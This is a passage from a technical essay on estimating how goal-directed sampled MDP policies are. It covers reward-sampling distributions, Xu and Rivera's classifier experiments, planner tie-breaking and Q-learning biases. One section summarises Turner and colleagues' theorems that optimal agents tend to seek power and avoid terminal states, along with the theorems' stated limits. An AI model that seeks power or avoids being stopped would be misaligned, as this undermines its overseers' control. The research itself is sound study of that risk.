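We can see this by varying only b, with γ = 0.9, a = 0.5, c = −0.4 and d = −0.1. If b is below 0.44, the agent should go to A and stay there (stay/switch). If b is above 0.6, it should go to B and stay there (switch/stay). Between these values stay/stay is optimal, because the agent earns less by moving than by staying where it is. Stay/switch is therefore optimal for 72 per cent of the values of b between −1 and 1, switch/stay for 20 per cent and stay/stay for 8 per cent. Averaging these shares over all values of a, c and d gives the probabilities in the table.

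A policy is optimal when the reward function satisfies |S| × (|A| − 1) linear inequalities with no constant term, or 30 inequalities for ten states and four actions. The boundary of each inequality is a hyperplane through the zero reward function, so the region where the policy is optimal is the part of a cone inside the cube, with its tip at that point. Ties occur on these hyperplanes, which have no volume in the cube. USS produces ties more often because it samples slices of the cube where many coordinates are zero, and a hyperplane can contain part of such a slice.

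Another picture explains why some wedges are so narrow. Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, in *Uncertainty and Stochasticity of Optimal Policies*, study long-run average reward and show that it is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. It isn't a linear function of the policy, even if the agent observes the state fully. The same holds for discounted reward if we discount the frequencies too. Suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal probability and γ is 0.9. The discounted frequencies of the four transitions, scaled to add up to 1, are:

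| Policy | Stay in A | Stay in B | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay/stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| stay/switch | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| switch/stay | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| switch/switch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy's expected reward is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. The four rows are the corners of a flat quadrilateral, and randomised policies make up the rest of it. A reward function defines a direction, and the optimal policy is the corner furthest in that direction. A sharper corner is optimal for more directions. Stay/stay lies almost on the line between the two settling policies, so its corner has an angle of more than 170 degrees.

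This also lets us check how much the results depend on the uniform distribution. If we draw the four rewards from a normal distribution with mean zero, all directions are equally likely, and a corner with an angle of θ degrees has probability (180 − θ)/360. At γ = 0.9 this gives 2.4 per cent for stay/stay, 30.4 per cent for switch/switch and 33.6 per cent for each of the settling policies, compared with 2.9, 29.2 and 34.0 per cent under the uniform distribution. The ranking stays the same and the ratios change little, except that the ratio for stay/stay falls from about 0.12 to 0.09.

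The agent can consider only corners because it knows which state it is in. Montúfar and colleagues also consider agents with an imperfect sensor, for which the best policy may have to be random. They prove that if a sensor reading can come from at most k states, the agent never needs to randomise among more than k actions in response, and that some problems require all k. Sampling only deterministic policies could therefore miss the best policies for such agents.

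### Why URS favours keeping options open

Computing volumes becomes impractical with more than a few states, but we can sometimes tell which of two volumes is larger without computing either. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to examine the claim that intelligent agents would seek power whatever their goals. Critics say this claim projects human instincts onto machines. The paper studies what optimal policies tend to do in a given environment when the reward function varies.

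They assign rewards to states. Their main quantity is the optimality probability of an action in a state, which is the probability that a randomly drawn reward function has at least one optimal policy that takes this action. Without ties, this equals the total URS probability of all policies that take the action. With ties, each tied action counts in full, so the optimality probabilities can add up to more than 1.

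The paper's running example is a small graph. From the starting state the agent can go left, go right, or enter a dead end where it remains forever. Left and right each lead through an entrance to two rooms. The agent can stay in either room on the right, but on the left it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left side, plus the option of staying in the second room.

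Take any reward function that makes left strictly better than right. Swap the rewards of the two entrances, and swap the rewards of the rooms on the left with those of the matching rooms on the right. The agent can now earn on the right whatever it could earn on the left before, so right is strictly better. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so two different functions never turn into the same one. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right.

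The reverse isn't true. If the reward is 1 in the left room where the agent can't stay, 1 in the matching room on the right, and 0 everywhere else, the agent can collect 1 in every step on the right but only in every second step on the left. Swapping the left and right rewards leaves this reward function unchanged, so going right is better both before and after the swap.

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by comparing all the ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states. Right beats left for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start with, right is strictly better in at least as many of these reassignments as left is. They state the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, of which a single reward function is a special case. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, reassigning them leaves the distribution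 unchanged. The comparison then applies to the distribution itself, so URS with rewards on states picks right at least as often as left.

As γ approaches 1, with independent uniform rewards, right is optimal for about 47 per cent of reward functions, left for 29 per cent and the dead end for 24 per cent. So "most" here doesn't mean that right is optimal for a majority of reward functions, although it is optimal more often than left.

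### Power and its limits as a predictor

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the optimal value of a state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

POWER excludes the current state's reward because the agent is already there and cannot control it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A right-hand room where the agent can stay or move to the other room and stay there has 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The left-hand room where the agent can stay has (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. This is less than 2/3 because the agent can visit the other room only every second step.

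An action seeks power, in this sense, if it leads to states with higher POWER. Turner and colleagues show that such actions aren't always more likely to be optimal. In their example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, but north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to everything the other one does and more, but for most reward functions the agent doesn't need the extra option and going north is a detour. POWER can rank actions differently from their probability of being optimal because it takes into account how much the agent can earn on average, not just which action earns more. A coherence ratio based on URS measures optimality, so a high ratio doesn't by itself indicate a power-seeking policy.

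The strongest results concern agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Only the loop such an agent ends up in affects this average, and these agents tend towards parts of the environment that contain more loops. In particular, they tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay forever. If the agent can reach 1,000 such states and the rewards are independent, a given one is best with a probability of at most 1/1,000. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a moment in Pac-Man when a ghost will catch the player if they go left. Under the same game rules, avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions that could replace the score. The result doesn't extend to states the agent only passes through, so a robot that is unlikely to stay in the centre of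 a room forever may well still cross it.

Xu and Rivera drew on this work when choosing what to look for in sampled policies. They expected URS policies to avoid self-loops (actions that leave the agent where it is) and to explore for longer before repeating themselves. The two-state environment supports the expectation about self-loops only when rewards are on transitions. In that case, with γ = 0.9, a URS policy has 0.74 self-loops on average, compared with 1 under UPS. With rewards on states, a URS policy always has exactly one self-loop, so the average is the same as under UPS.

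The theorems have clear limits as evidence about real AI systems. The definition of "most" gives every reassignment of rewards the same weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely in practice and that designers try to specify good reward functions. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to a wider range of decision procedures that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing their parameters.

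One example shows how a learner can reverse the tendency. In the starting state, there are an enormous number of actions, half leading left and half leading right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them require one specific action each, and all other actions lead to the third. If the rewards are independent and only the final state matters, the best final state is on the right with probability 3/5, so an optimal agent goes right with that probability. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the two special actions. It knows of two final states on the left and one on the right, so it goes left with probability 2/3. Both agents pursue the same randomly drawn goals, so the difference comes entirely from which final states the learner has discovered.

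### When the environment is random instead

So far the environment was fixed and the reward varied. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* instead fixes the reward and draws the environment at random. The reward can be any function on n states that doesn't give them all the same value. For each state and each of m actions, every probability distribution over the next state is equally likely. The main theorem is that each of the m^n deterministic policies is then the unique optimum in the same volume of environments.

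The proof also relies on swapping, but it swaps the effects of actions instead of rewards:

1. Take two policies, π and π′, and an environment in which π is optimal.
2. In every state where the two policies choose different actions, exchange the effects of those two actions. If π goes up and π′ goes down, then "up" now does what "down" used to do, and the reverse.
3. In the new environment, π′ moves between states exactly as π did in the old one. Since rewards depend only on the states, it earns the same amount.
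4. Every competing policy also has a counterpart that earns what the competitor earned before. As none of them beat π in the old environment, none beats π′ in the new one.
5. The exchange only reorders the numbers that describe the environment, and doing it twice restores the original. It therefore preserves volume, so the environments that favour π take up as much space as those that favour π′.

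Ties between policies don't affect the count. The difference between two policies' values is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing an environment in which one policy does better than the other.

The theorem covers discounted rewards, long-run averages and, under a mild condition, rewards over a limited number of steps. It applies to deterministic policies without memory. The result holds for any distribution over environments that doesn't change when we relabel the actions, not just the uniform one.

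The paper uses the theorem to calculate that learning which of m^n equally likely policies is optimal provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This is 2 bits for two states and two actions, and 20 bits for ten states and four actions. No other distribution over environments could provide more information on average, because a choice among m^n possibilities can convey at most n log₂ m bits.

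The theorem implies that a list of actions can provide no information about the coherence ratio without a description of what the actions do. In the two-state example, with a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, the optimal policy is to stay in A and switch in B. If the actions are labelled 1 and 2, and a separate coin flip in each state decides which label means "stay", the optimal policy appears as 1/1, 1/2, 2/1 or 2/2 with equal probability, exactly as under UPS. A classifier given only these labels can't do better than chance, so its best estimate of the ratio is 1 for every policy. If it is also told which label means "stay" in each state, it can recognise the optimal policy and give it a ratio of 4, because UPS produces that policy a quarter of the time.

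Drawing the reward at random as well, as URS does, doesn't change this. The theorem holds for every non-constant reward function on states, so it also holds on average over them. If rewards are independent across transitions, we can swap the rewards along with the actions, and the swapped combination is as likely as the original. Deterministic environments need separate treatment because they have zero volume in the space of all environments and can produce ties between policies. The relabelling argument still works for them if ties are broken uniformly at random.

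Xu and Rivera generated their small MDPs at random, so this result limits what their classifiers could learn from the actions alone. Such a classifier can beat chance only if something breaks the symmetry between the labels. The program that generates the environments might break it, for instance by always making action 1 the one that keeps the agent in place. A solver that breaks ties by a fixed rule would also break the symmetry, and the classifier would then label policies as goal-directed because of the solver's tie-breaking rule.

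## Experiments with exactly solved decision processes

The experiments that come closest to the ideal use environments small enough to solve with a planner, an algorithm that computes an optimal policy from known rewards and transition probabilities. The planner doesn't learn by trial and error, so poor exploration or unfinished training can't distort the sample. Xu and Rivera ran their first tests of the coherence ratio in such environments.

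### Ten states and four actions

The experiments used 10,000 deterministic MDPs with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Every state had at least one self-loop action, so the agent could always stay where it was. The rewards came from USS, with the number k of rewarded transitions drawn uniformly from 1 to 40. Half of the MDPs were solved, the other half were assigned random policies, and classifiers were trained to tell the two groups apart. The experiments also compared URS with UPS, and USS with URS.

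The classifiers didn't receive the rewards, only information about the policy and the environment. As each MDP contributed a single policy, a classifier could succeed only by finding patterns that hold across many environments. Xu and Rivera used two kinds of classifier: logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, and a neural network with three layers of 64 units. They tried three sets of inputs:

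- **Raw description:** the policy as a list of ten action numbers, together with the full transition table and the discount rate.
- **Loops:** for each starting state, the number of steps before the agent enters a loop, and the length of that loop.
- **Options:** for each starting state, whether the policy stays there, and the number of "out-arrows" along its path. A state's out-arrows are the states that the agent can reach from it in one step.

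The loop features work because an agent with a fixed policy in a finite deterministic MDP must eventually return to a state it has visited before, and from then on it repeats itself. For example, an agent that starts in state 1 and moves to 2, 3, 4 and back to 3 enters a loop of length two after two steps. Xu and Rivera expected optimal policies both to explore for longer and to use longer loops, because longer loops can include more rewards.

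### Which features distinguished optimal policies

Self-loops were the best predictor, followed by out-arrows and then distance to a loop. Optimal policies had fewer self-loops and more out-arrows than random ones. Xu and Rivera had expected differences in this direction from Turner and colleagues' work on POWER, although they describe the match as weak evidence. Combining the feature sets raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression.

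A rough calculation shows why optimal policies avoid most self-loops when every transition has a reward. If the neighbouring states are worth 7 each and the best move out of the current state has a reward of 0.5, leaving is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8. Staying forever for a reward of r per step is worth 10r, so it is better only if r exceeds 0.68. A reward drawn from U[−1, 1] exceeds 0.68 only 16 per cent of the time, whereas a random policy picks a self-loop in at least a quarter of the states on average.

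The strength of this signal depends on how Xu and Rivera built the environments. A random policy has 3.25 self-loops on average if one action in each state is a self-loop and the other three lead to random states, but only one if all four lead to random states. Guaranteeing a self-loop in each state therefore gives optimal policies many more self-loops to avoid. Xu and Rivera found that random deterministic MDPs without this guarantee were harder to classify.

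The features also overlap, which helps explain why combining them added little. An agent that stays in its starting state collects at most four out-arrows. In the environments just described, a state has about 3.4 out-arrows on average, so a path through five states collects about 17. The out-arrow count thus largely measures how many states the agent visits, and an agent can have a high count without preferring states with more options than usual.

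A classifier's accuracy should be compared with the best achievable accuracy, which may be below 100 per cent. In the two-state environment with rewards on transitions and γ = 0.9, stay/stay has a probability of 0.029 under URS and 0.25 under UPS, while the other three policies are all more common under URS. The best classifier therefore attributes stay/stay to UPS and everything else to URS, and is right only 61 per cent of the time. It only needs to count self-loops, because stay/stay is the only policy with two. The best achievable accuracy can be higher in larger environments, where differences in many states can add up.

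The raw description contains all the information that the other two feature sets use, but logistic regression can't extract it. Whether a policy takes a self-loop in a state depends on which action it chooses and where that action leads. A weighted sum of the policy and the transition table can't represent this combination. If the action numbers themselves carry no information, each input has the same average for optimal and random policies, and the best logistic classifier assigns every policy a probability of one half. This fits Xu and Rivera's observation that adding the transition table and the discount rate made no practical difference. (The discount rate was the same throughout, so it couldn't help.)

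The neural network could in principle learn the combination, but it would have to learn from 10,000 examples which of the 400 entries in the transition table belong to the chosen actions. So although it did no better than logistic regression, the hand-picked features may still miss something that distinguishes optimal policies. Xu and Rivera suggest that a better choice would be a graph neural network, whose structure follows the connections between states.

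### Why sparse and dense rewards looked alike

None of their classifiers or features could reliably distinguish USS from URS in these MDPs. This is unsurprising given how they sampled sparsity, since only one draw in ten has fewer than five rewards. Even a classifier that recognised every policy from these very sparse draws would be only 55 per cent accurate if all other USS policies looked exactly like URS policies.

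The result is therefore weak evidence about rewards that are sparse in almost every draw. It affects the proposal to estimate USS/UPS in two steps, with URS in between, because in these MDPs nearly all of the detectable difference between USS and UPS lies in the step from UPS to URS. The other factor, USS/URS, is too close to 1, or too hard to learn, for the classifiers to measure.

### A control with random transition probabilities

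Xu and Rivera also tried environments with less structure. For each state and action, they drew the probabilities of the next states from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. They drew 10,000 reward functions and computed an optimal policy for each by value iteration or policy iteration. (Policy iteration alternates between calculating the current policy's values and switching to the actions that look best given those values.) The most common policy appeared only one to three times, and making the rewards sparser did not change this. They concluded that the distribution of optimal policies was roughly uniform, and they found a similar but slightly weaker result for random deterministic MDPs.

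Policies should be nearly uniform here because actions differ much more in immediate reward than in discounted future value. In a process with ten states, four actions and one reward for each state-action pair, the immediate rewards have a standard deviation of 0.58. The values of the states vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.33, because each depends mainly on the best of four rewards. The transition probabilities come from a flat Dirichlet distribution, under which all lists of probabilities are equally likely, so every action leads to a random mixture of all ten states. This averaging shrinks the differences in future value between actions to about 0.09 after discounting.

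The immediate reward therefore determines most choices, much as it does when γ is 0, where URS coincides with UPS. In a deterministic MDP, each action leads to a single state, so there is no averaging over next states. Future values then vary at least half as much as immediate rewards, so we should expect a less even distribution.

Counting how often the most common policy appears is a poor way to detect unevenness. There are 4^10 possible policies, about 105 times the number of draws. A policy with a coherence ratio of 100 would appear about once in 10,000 draws, so we can learn almost nothing about its ratio from a single appearance. The table compares three hypothetical versions of URS, each spread evenly over a different share of the policies.

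| Share of policies that URS can produce | Coherence ratio of these policies | Appearances of the commonest policy in 10,000 draws | Highest possible accuracy against UPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 2 (86% of the time) or 3 | 50% |
| one half | 2 | 2 (55%) or 3 (45%) | 75% |
| one tenth | 10 | 3 (70%) or 4 (30%) | 95% |

In the last row, nine tenths of all policies are never optimal, and an ideal classifier could separate URS from UPS almost perfectly, but the most common policy would still usually appear only three times. A count of one to three rules out extreme concentration on a few policies, but it doesn't rule out the moderate unevenness that a coherence ratio should detect.

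The lower end of the reported range is also puzzling. If the draws were uniform over 4^10 policies, we would expect about 48 pairs of matching policies among 10,000 draws, and the probability of no match would be less than one in 10^20. Any unevenness would make matches more likely. If no policy appeared twice, the environment must have had more than 4^10 policies, or there must have been fewer than 10,000 draws.

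The number of matching pairs provides a much better test and needs no additional data. For n draws, the expected number is

n(n − 1)/2 × sum over π of P(π | URS)².

The sum is the average probability of a policy drawn by URS, which equals the average coherence ratio of such policies divided by 4^10. For n = 10,000, the formula gives about 48 times the average ratio, so the three distributions in the table would produce about 48, 95 and 477 pairs. The first count varies by about 7 by chance, so 10,000 draws are enough to detect an average ratio as low as about 1.3. This test can show whether there is anything for a classifier to find, but not which policies URS favours.

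### How to sample evenly among ties

A planner avoids learning errors, but it doesn't necessarily sample evenly from the set of optimal policies. Most planners return a single policy, so if several are optimal, the program has to choose one.

The ideal sampler chooses uniformly and independently from the set A\*(s) of tied best actions in each state s. This works because every combination of tied best actions is itself optimal, which isn't obvious, since one might worry that mixing the choices of two optimal policies could produce a bad one. Take any policy that always picks from A\*(s). In a deterministic MDP the best value of a state then equals the reward for the chosen action plus γ times the best value of the next state. Applying this n times gives

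V\*(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γ^n V\*(s_n),

where the r's are the rewards that the policy collects. As n grows, the last term shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and the values are bounded. The policy's own rewards therefore add up to the best possible value. With random transitions the same argument applies to averages. Conversely, if a policy picks an action outside A\*(s) in some state, it earns less than V\*(s) when it starts there, so it isn't optimal.

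The optimal set is therefore the product of the sets A\*(s), and its size is the product of their sizes. If three states have two optimal actions each, one has four, and the other six have one, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 optimal policies. Choosing uniformly and independently from A\*(s) in each state gives each policy a probability of 1/32.

Discounting is essential to this proof. If γ were 1 and the only reward came on reaching the goal, an agent could walk away from the goal and come back without lowering its return. Each step of a policy could then be part of some optimal route, but the policy might still lead the agent in circles and never reach the goal.

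### How planners break ties

Xu and Rivera generated their MDPs with a Python package, *Markov Decision Process (MDP) Toolbox*. Its planners, including value iteration and policy iteration, build a table of Q-values and choose the action in each state with argmax, a function from the numerical library NumPy that returns the first entry when several share the maximum. The toolbox therefore picks the lowest-numbered of the tied actions rather than sampling uniformly from the optimal set.

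Under URS with rewards on transitions, the way ties are broken makes no difference, because ties have probability zero. Under USS it can matter a lot. Suppose only one transition has a nonzero reward, and it is negative. Every policy that avoids this transition is optimal. Three actions tie in one state and four in each of the other nine, so there are 3 × 4^9 = 786,432 optimal policies. Drawing evenly among them gives each a coherence ratio of 4/3. Policy iteration in the toolbox always returns the same one, which takes the first action in every state, or the second where the first carries the penalty.

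With k drawn evenly from 1 to 40, all rewards are negative in 2.5 per cent of cases, or about 125 of the 5,000 MDPs that Xu and Rivera solved. If we fixed the environment and redrew only the rewards, the policy that takes the first action everywhere would come up in at least 1.5 per cent of draws. UPS produces that policy about once in a million draws, so the policy's ratio would exceed 15,000, entirely because of how the actions are numbered.

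The effect of this on the main experiments depends on the classifier's inputs. If the actions are numbered randomly and independently in every state, the lowest-numbered tied action is equally likely to be any of them. Averaged over many MDPs, the fixed rule then has the same effect on self-loops and out-arrows as choosing uniformly at random among the tied actions, because these features don't depend on the numbering. The raw description includes the action numbers, so a classifier could use it to recognise policies that choose low-numbered actions unusually often.

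Random numbering isn't automatic, however. The MDP Toolbox's random generator takes the numbers of states and actions and an optional mask marking transitions that must have probability zero. It has no setting for guaranteed self-loops, so the experimenters have to add them. If their code always makes the self-loop the first action, the planner will pick it whenever it ties for best, which would add self-loops to the optimal policies and weaken the reported effect. The effect would be strengthened if the self-loop always came last, because the planner would never pick it in a tie.

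Tie-breaking would have a more visible effect in the Dirichlet control, because the environment stays fixed while the rewards change. With a single reward per draw, policy iteration in the toolbox would return the policy that takes the first action everywhere in at least 37.5 per cent of draws, or about 3,750 in 10,000. No policy appeared more than three times, so if the control used this solver, it can't have included rewards that sparse. Its finding that sparsity made no difference then doesn't extend to the extreme cases, where ties are most common.

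With rewards on states, any two actions with the same effect tie, even if every state has a different reward. In a ten-state MDP with one self-loop and three random transitions per state, about half of the states contain at least one such pair. When the two actions in a pair are the only optimal ones in a state, an even draw chooses each half the time, but the toolbox always returns the first. If this happens in five states for the same reward function, the toolbox always returns the same one of 32 optimal policies.

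The numbering doesn't decide every tie in practice, because computers store values with limited precision. Two actions with the same reward and the same next state produce identical entries in the table. But if two different routes have equal value, rounding may make one look slightly better, and argmax then selects it regardless of its number. Value iteration adds a further approximation. By default, the toolbox stops it once the policy should be within 0.01 of the optimum, so it can return a slightly inferior action when the best two are very close. Standard policy iteration avoids this approximation by solving for the values directly.

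An exact sampler needs a tolerance large enough to catch ties hidden by rounding but small enough not to create false ones. MDPtoolbox, the R edition of the toolbox, includes a function that computes a set of near-optimal actions for each state. If the tolerance is suitably small, the experimenter only has to add a random choice from each set. Alternatively, the experimenter can shuffle the action numbers separately in each state before solving the MDP and restore the original numbering afterwards. This makes the first-action rule choose evenly among exactly equal entries, but it doesn't recover ties that rounding has broken.

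## How tabular Q-learning changes the distribution

A planner may break ties unevenly, but it nearly always returns an optimal policy. Q-learning may also break ties unevenly, and it often returns a suboptimal policy. In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, an earlier account of the coherence ratio, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) warned that if the process that finds near-optimal policies has inductive biases, it is difficult to sample uniformly from those policies because nobody can generate them all.

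### The bias term

For a reward function R, let A(π | R) be the probability that a training run on R ends with the policy π (A stands for "algorithm"). Two runs on the same reward function can end differently, because start states and exploratory moves are random. Learned URS replaces the even draw from the optimal set with this probability:

P(π | learned URS) = average over R of A(π | R)

A classifier that separates learned URS from UPS estimates the ratio of this quantity to P(π | UPS). In logarithms, this is

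log [P(π | learned URS) / P(π | UPS)] = log [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)] + B_URS(π),

where B_URS(π) = log [P(π | learned URS) / P(π | URS)].

The first term on the right is the quantity we want. The second is the bias, which is positive for policies that training returns too often and negative for those it returns too rarely. UPS involves no training, so it cannot offset the bias, and the full bias remains in the estimate.

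If both samples come from training runs, the estimate becomes

log [P(π | learned USS) / P(π | learned URS)] = log [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] + B_USS(π) − B_URS(π).

The bias now cancels for a policy if training changes its probability by the same factor under both reward distributions. Using the same algorithm, step size and number of episodes doesn't guarantee this, because A(π | R) depends on the reward function.

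The formulas assume that the ideal gives the policy a positive probability. In the two-state environment with rewards on states, stay/stay has probability zero under URS. If training returns it, the bias is infinite and the policy's ratio is positive when it should be 0.

A(π | R) can differ from the ideal in two ways. Some runs may fail to reach Π\*(R), and those that reach it may return some members more often than others. More training usually reduces the first error but needn't affect the second. Measuring the trained policies' reward can't reveal the second error, since all members of Π\*(R) earn the same reward.

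Even a learner that always finds an optimal policy can be biased, depending on how reward functions are sampled. Under URS with rewards on transitions, there is almost always only one optimal policy, so this learner reproduces the ideal distribution exactly and B_URS is zero. Under USS, many reward functions have several optimal policies, and B_USS is nonzero if the learner finds some of them more often than others.

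### Starting values, untouched rows and ties

An entry in the Q-table keeps part of its starting value for a long time. If it starts at q₀ and every update moves it towards the same target T, its value after n updates is

T + (1 − α)^n × (q₀ − T).

With a step size of 0.01, 90 per cent of the initial error remains after ten updates and 37 per cent after a hundred. Starting values that are too high make the least-tried actions look best, and starting values that are too low make the most-tried actions look best.

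A starting value of zero can be too high or too low, depending on the rewards. Suppose the agent receives 0.5 for being in a certain state, whatever it does there, and has tried one action six times and another four times. Ignoring the value of later states, their entries are about 0.029 and 0.020, so the greedy policy picks the first. If the reward is −0.5, both entries are negative and it picks the second. The two actions may be equally good, but the choice depends on how often the agent has tried each one. This matters particularly in Taxi, where Xu and Rivera put rewards on states. Every action in a given state earns the same immediate reward, so early differences within a row largely reflect how often the agent has tried each action.

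Starting values also influence where the agent goes. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) filled in part of a Q-table from demonstrations and found that even one demonstration concentrated the agent's exploration on the surrounding states. *ReversedQ* (2026) describes a related algorithm that starts with high values to encourage exploration. Halving these values, to the highest total reward the environment allows, had a big effect on performance.

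If the agent never visits a state, that state's whole row in the Q-table keeps its starting values. If these are all equal, a program that uses NumPy's argmax picks action 0 for that state. The policy may then fall outside Π\*(R), although the error doesn't reduce the reward earned from the usual start states. So a perfect score in training doesn't prove that a policy is in Π\*(R).

The convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't cover such rows, because it requires infinitely many visits to every state. It also requires step-size conditions similar to those van Hasselt gives for a variant of the algorithm in *Double Q-learning* (2010), where the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A constant step size such as 0.01 violates the condition on the squares, but this is harmless in a deterministic environment because there is no noise to average out.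 No choice of step size can make up for missing visits.

Exact ties can survive any amount of training. If two actions have the same true value and their entries reach exactly the same number, the tie-breaking rule picks the same action in every run. Such ties occur most easily when rewards are exactly zero, because an entry that starts at zero and receives only zeros never changes. In other cases, uneven visits or rounding leave a small difference between the entries, and the greedy policy picks whichever action has the larger entry.

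### Exploration

In Xu and Rivera's Taxi runs, the agent at first moves at random, so its visits don't depend on the reward. Once ε has fallen to 0.01, it mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value, and tries each of the other five only about once per 600 visits to a state. If the best action's Q-value is too low because the agent has rarely tried it, the agent has few chances to correct it. The agent corrects a Q-value that is too high sooner, because it keeps choosing that action until the value drops.

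The start states also matter. According to the *Taxi* documentation for Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym library, an episode begins in one of 300 states with equal probability, so each is the starting point about 33 times in 10,000 episodes. The remaining visits depend on where the agent goes, which depends on the reward. With random rewards on states, a greedy agent will usually settle in a good state and make most of its updates there, so it learns less about the rest of the environment.

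Sparse rewards make this problem worse. *Fill in the Blanks* notes that random exploration is unlikely to complete a sparse-reward task, and the agent has nothing to learn from until it first encounters a reward. A URS reward function, by contrast, provides information at every step. The two kinds of training run therefore differ in which rows they update and how often, so their biases are likely to differ too.

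### The upward bias of the maximum

Each update uses the largest entry in the next state's row. Suppose several actions are worth the same, but their entries have random errors that average zero. The largest entry is the one with the highest error, so the maximum is too high on average. If the errors are independent and standard normal, the maximum is too high by an average of 0.56 with two actions and 1.27 with six.

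Van Hasselt demonstrated this maximisation bias with roulette. The agent can choose among 170 bets or walk away, and almost every one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds that each updated every action, Q-learning with one common schedule of step sizes estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Walking away was worth $0, so the greedy policy would have kept gambling. Van Hasselt distinguishes this from the effect of optimistic starting values, because Q-learning can overestimate even actions the agent has tried many times.

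His remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables, using one to select the best next action and the other to estimate its value. In a small grid with very noisy rewards, it found much better policies than ordinary Q-learning, although within 10,000 steps its value estimate for the best action in the start state was hardly more accurate. The average error in the values is therefore a poor guide to learned URS, which depends only on which entry in each row is largest.

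The bias can also push an agent in a particular direction. In an example from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, going right ends the episode with a reward of zero. Going left leads to a state with many actions, each of which gives a random reward that is slightly negative on average. One of these actions usually looks good by luck, so the agent goes left too often. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) found that after 500 episodes Q-learning still chose left nearly twice as often as it should. In a similar example with eight actions on the left, *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) found a high probability of going left when there were few episodes. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that the error can also spread, because states that lead to an overvalued state become overvalued too.

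Maximisation bias could mislead a coherence classifier. It favours states with many actions whose values are poorly estimated, and the resulting behaviour can look much the same as keeping options open, which URS favours.

In van Hasselt's analysis, the bias comes from random rewards or transitions. Taxi has neither once the reward function has been drawn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) extends the argument to estimation errors of any kind, so a half-trained table could in principle be biased even in a deterministic environment.

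However, the extension doesn't apply if every entry starts at or below its optimal value Q\*. While this holds in a deterministic environment, the new estimate r + γ max Q(s′, a′) can't exceed r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′), which is Q\*(s, a). The updated entry lies between the old entry and the new estimate, so it can't exceed Q\*(s, a) either. The same argument applies to every later update, so no entry ever becomes too high.

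A table of zeros meets the starting condition if all optimal values are zero or positive. This is common under URS when the agent can reach a well-rewarded state and stay there. If some optimal values are negative, zero is too high for those entries. The maximum then passes the error to earlier states until the agent has tried enough actions to correct it. In Taxi, maximisation bias therefore probably matters less than starting values and incomplete training.

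### Small steps and early stopping

Suppose the agent can stay in a state forever and receive 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100. If the table starts at zero and the step size is 0.01, each update of this entry removes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining error, because the target depends on the entry itself. The estimate reaches about 9.5 after 1,000 updates and 63 after 10,000.

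Xu and Rivera trained their URS and USS tables in Taxi with this discount rate and step size for 10,000 episodes each. If the standard limit of 200 steps per episode applied, each run made at most two million updates. Ordinary episodes can update 400 rows of the table, with six entries each, so the average is at most 833 updates per entry. After 833 updates, the entry in our example would have reached 8 per cent of its true value. Real runs spread their updates unevenly, so the states where the agent settled may have received far more than the average, and others received far fewer.

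Values that are too low everywhere can still give the same policy, as long as each row of the table ranks the actions in the right order. But in a partly trained table, distant rewards usually count for too little relative to immediate ones, so the greedy policy is more short-sighted than the discount rate implies.

Small step sizes help average out noise. In a deterministic environment, tabular Q-learning would work with a step size of 1, because each new estimate is exact if the next state's row in the table is. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) reports that every Q-learning run converged even in a stochastic problem, with γ = 0.999 and step sizes from 0.5 to 0.99, all much larger than 0.01. For Taxi, *TabQL* (2026) found that tabular Q-learning eventually converges, but much more slowly than the method the paper proposes.

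Training can also be stopped early on purpose, to sample the near-optimal policies that the definition is meant to include. But policies with similar rewards aren't equally likely to appear during training, and a simple case shows how uneven the sample can be.

### The two-state environment after a little training

We return to the two states A and B, with a separate reward for each of the four transitions: a for staying in A, b for staying in B, c for switching from A to B, and d for switching from B to A. The table starts at zero. Each round updates all four entries once, using the table from the previous round. Real Q-learning updates one entry at a time, but we use rounds to make the calculation easy to follow.

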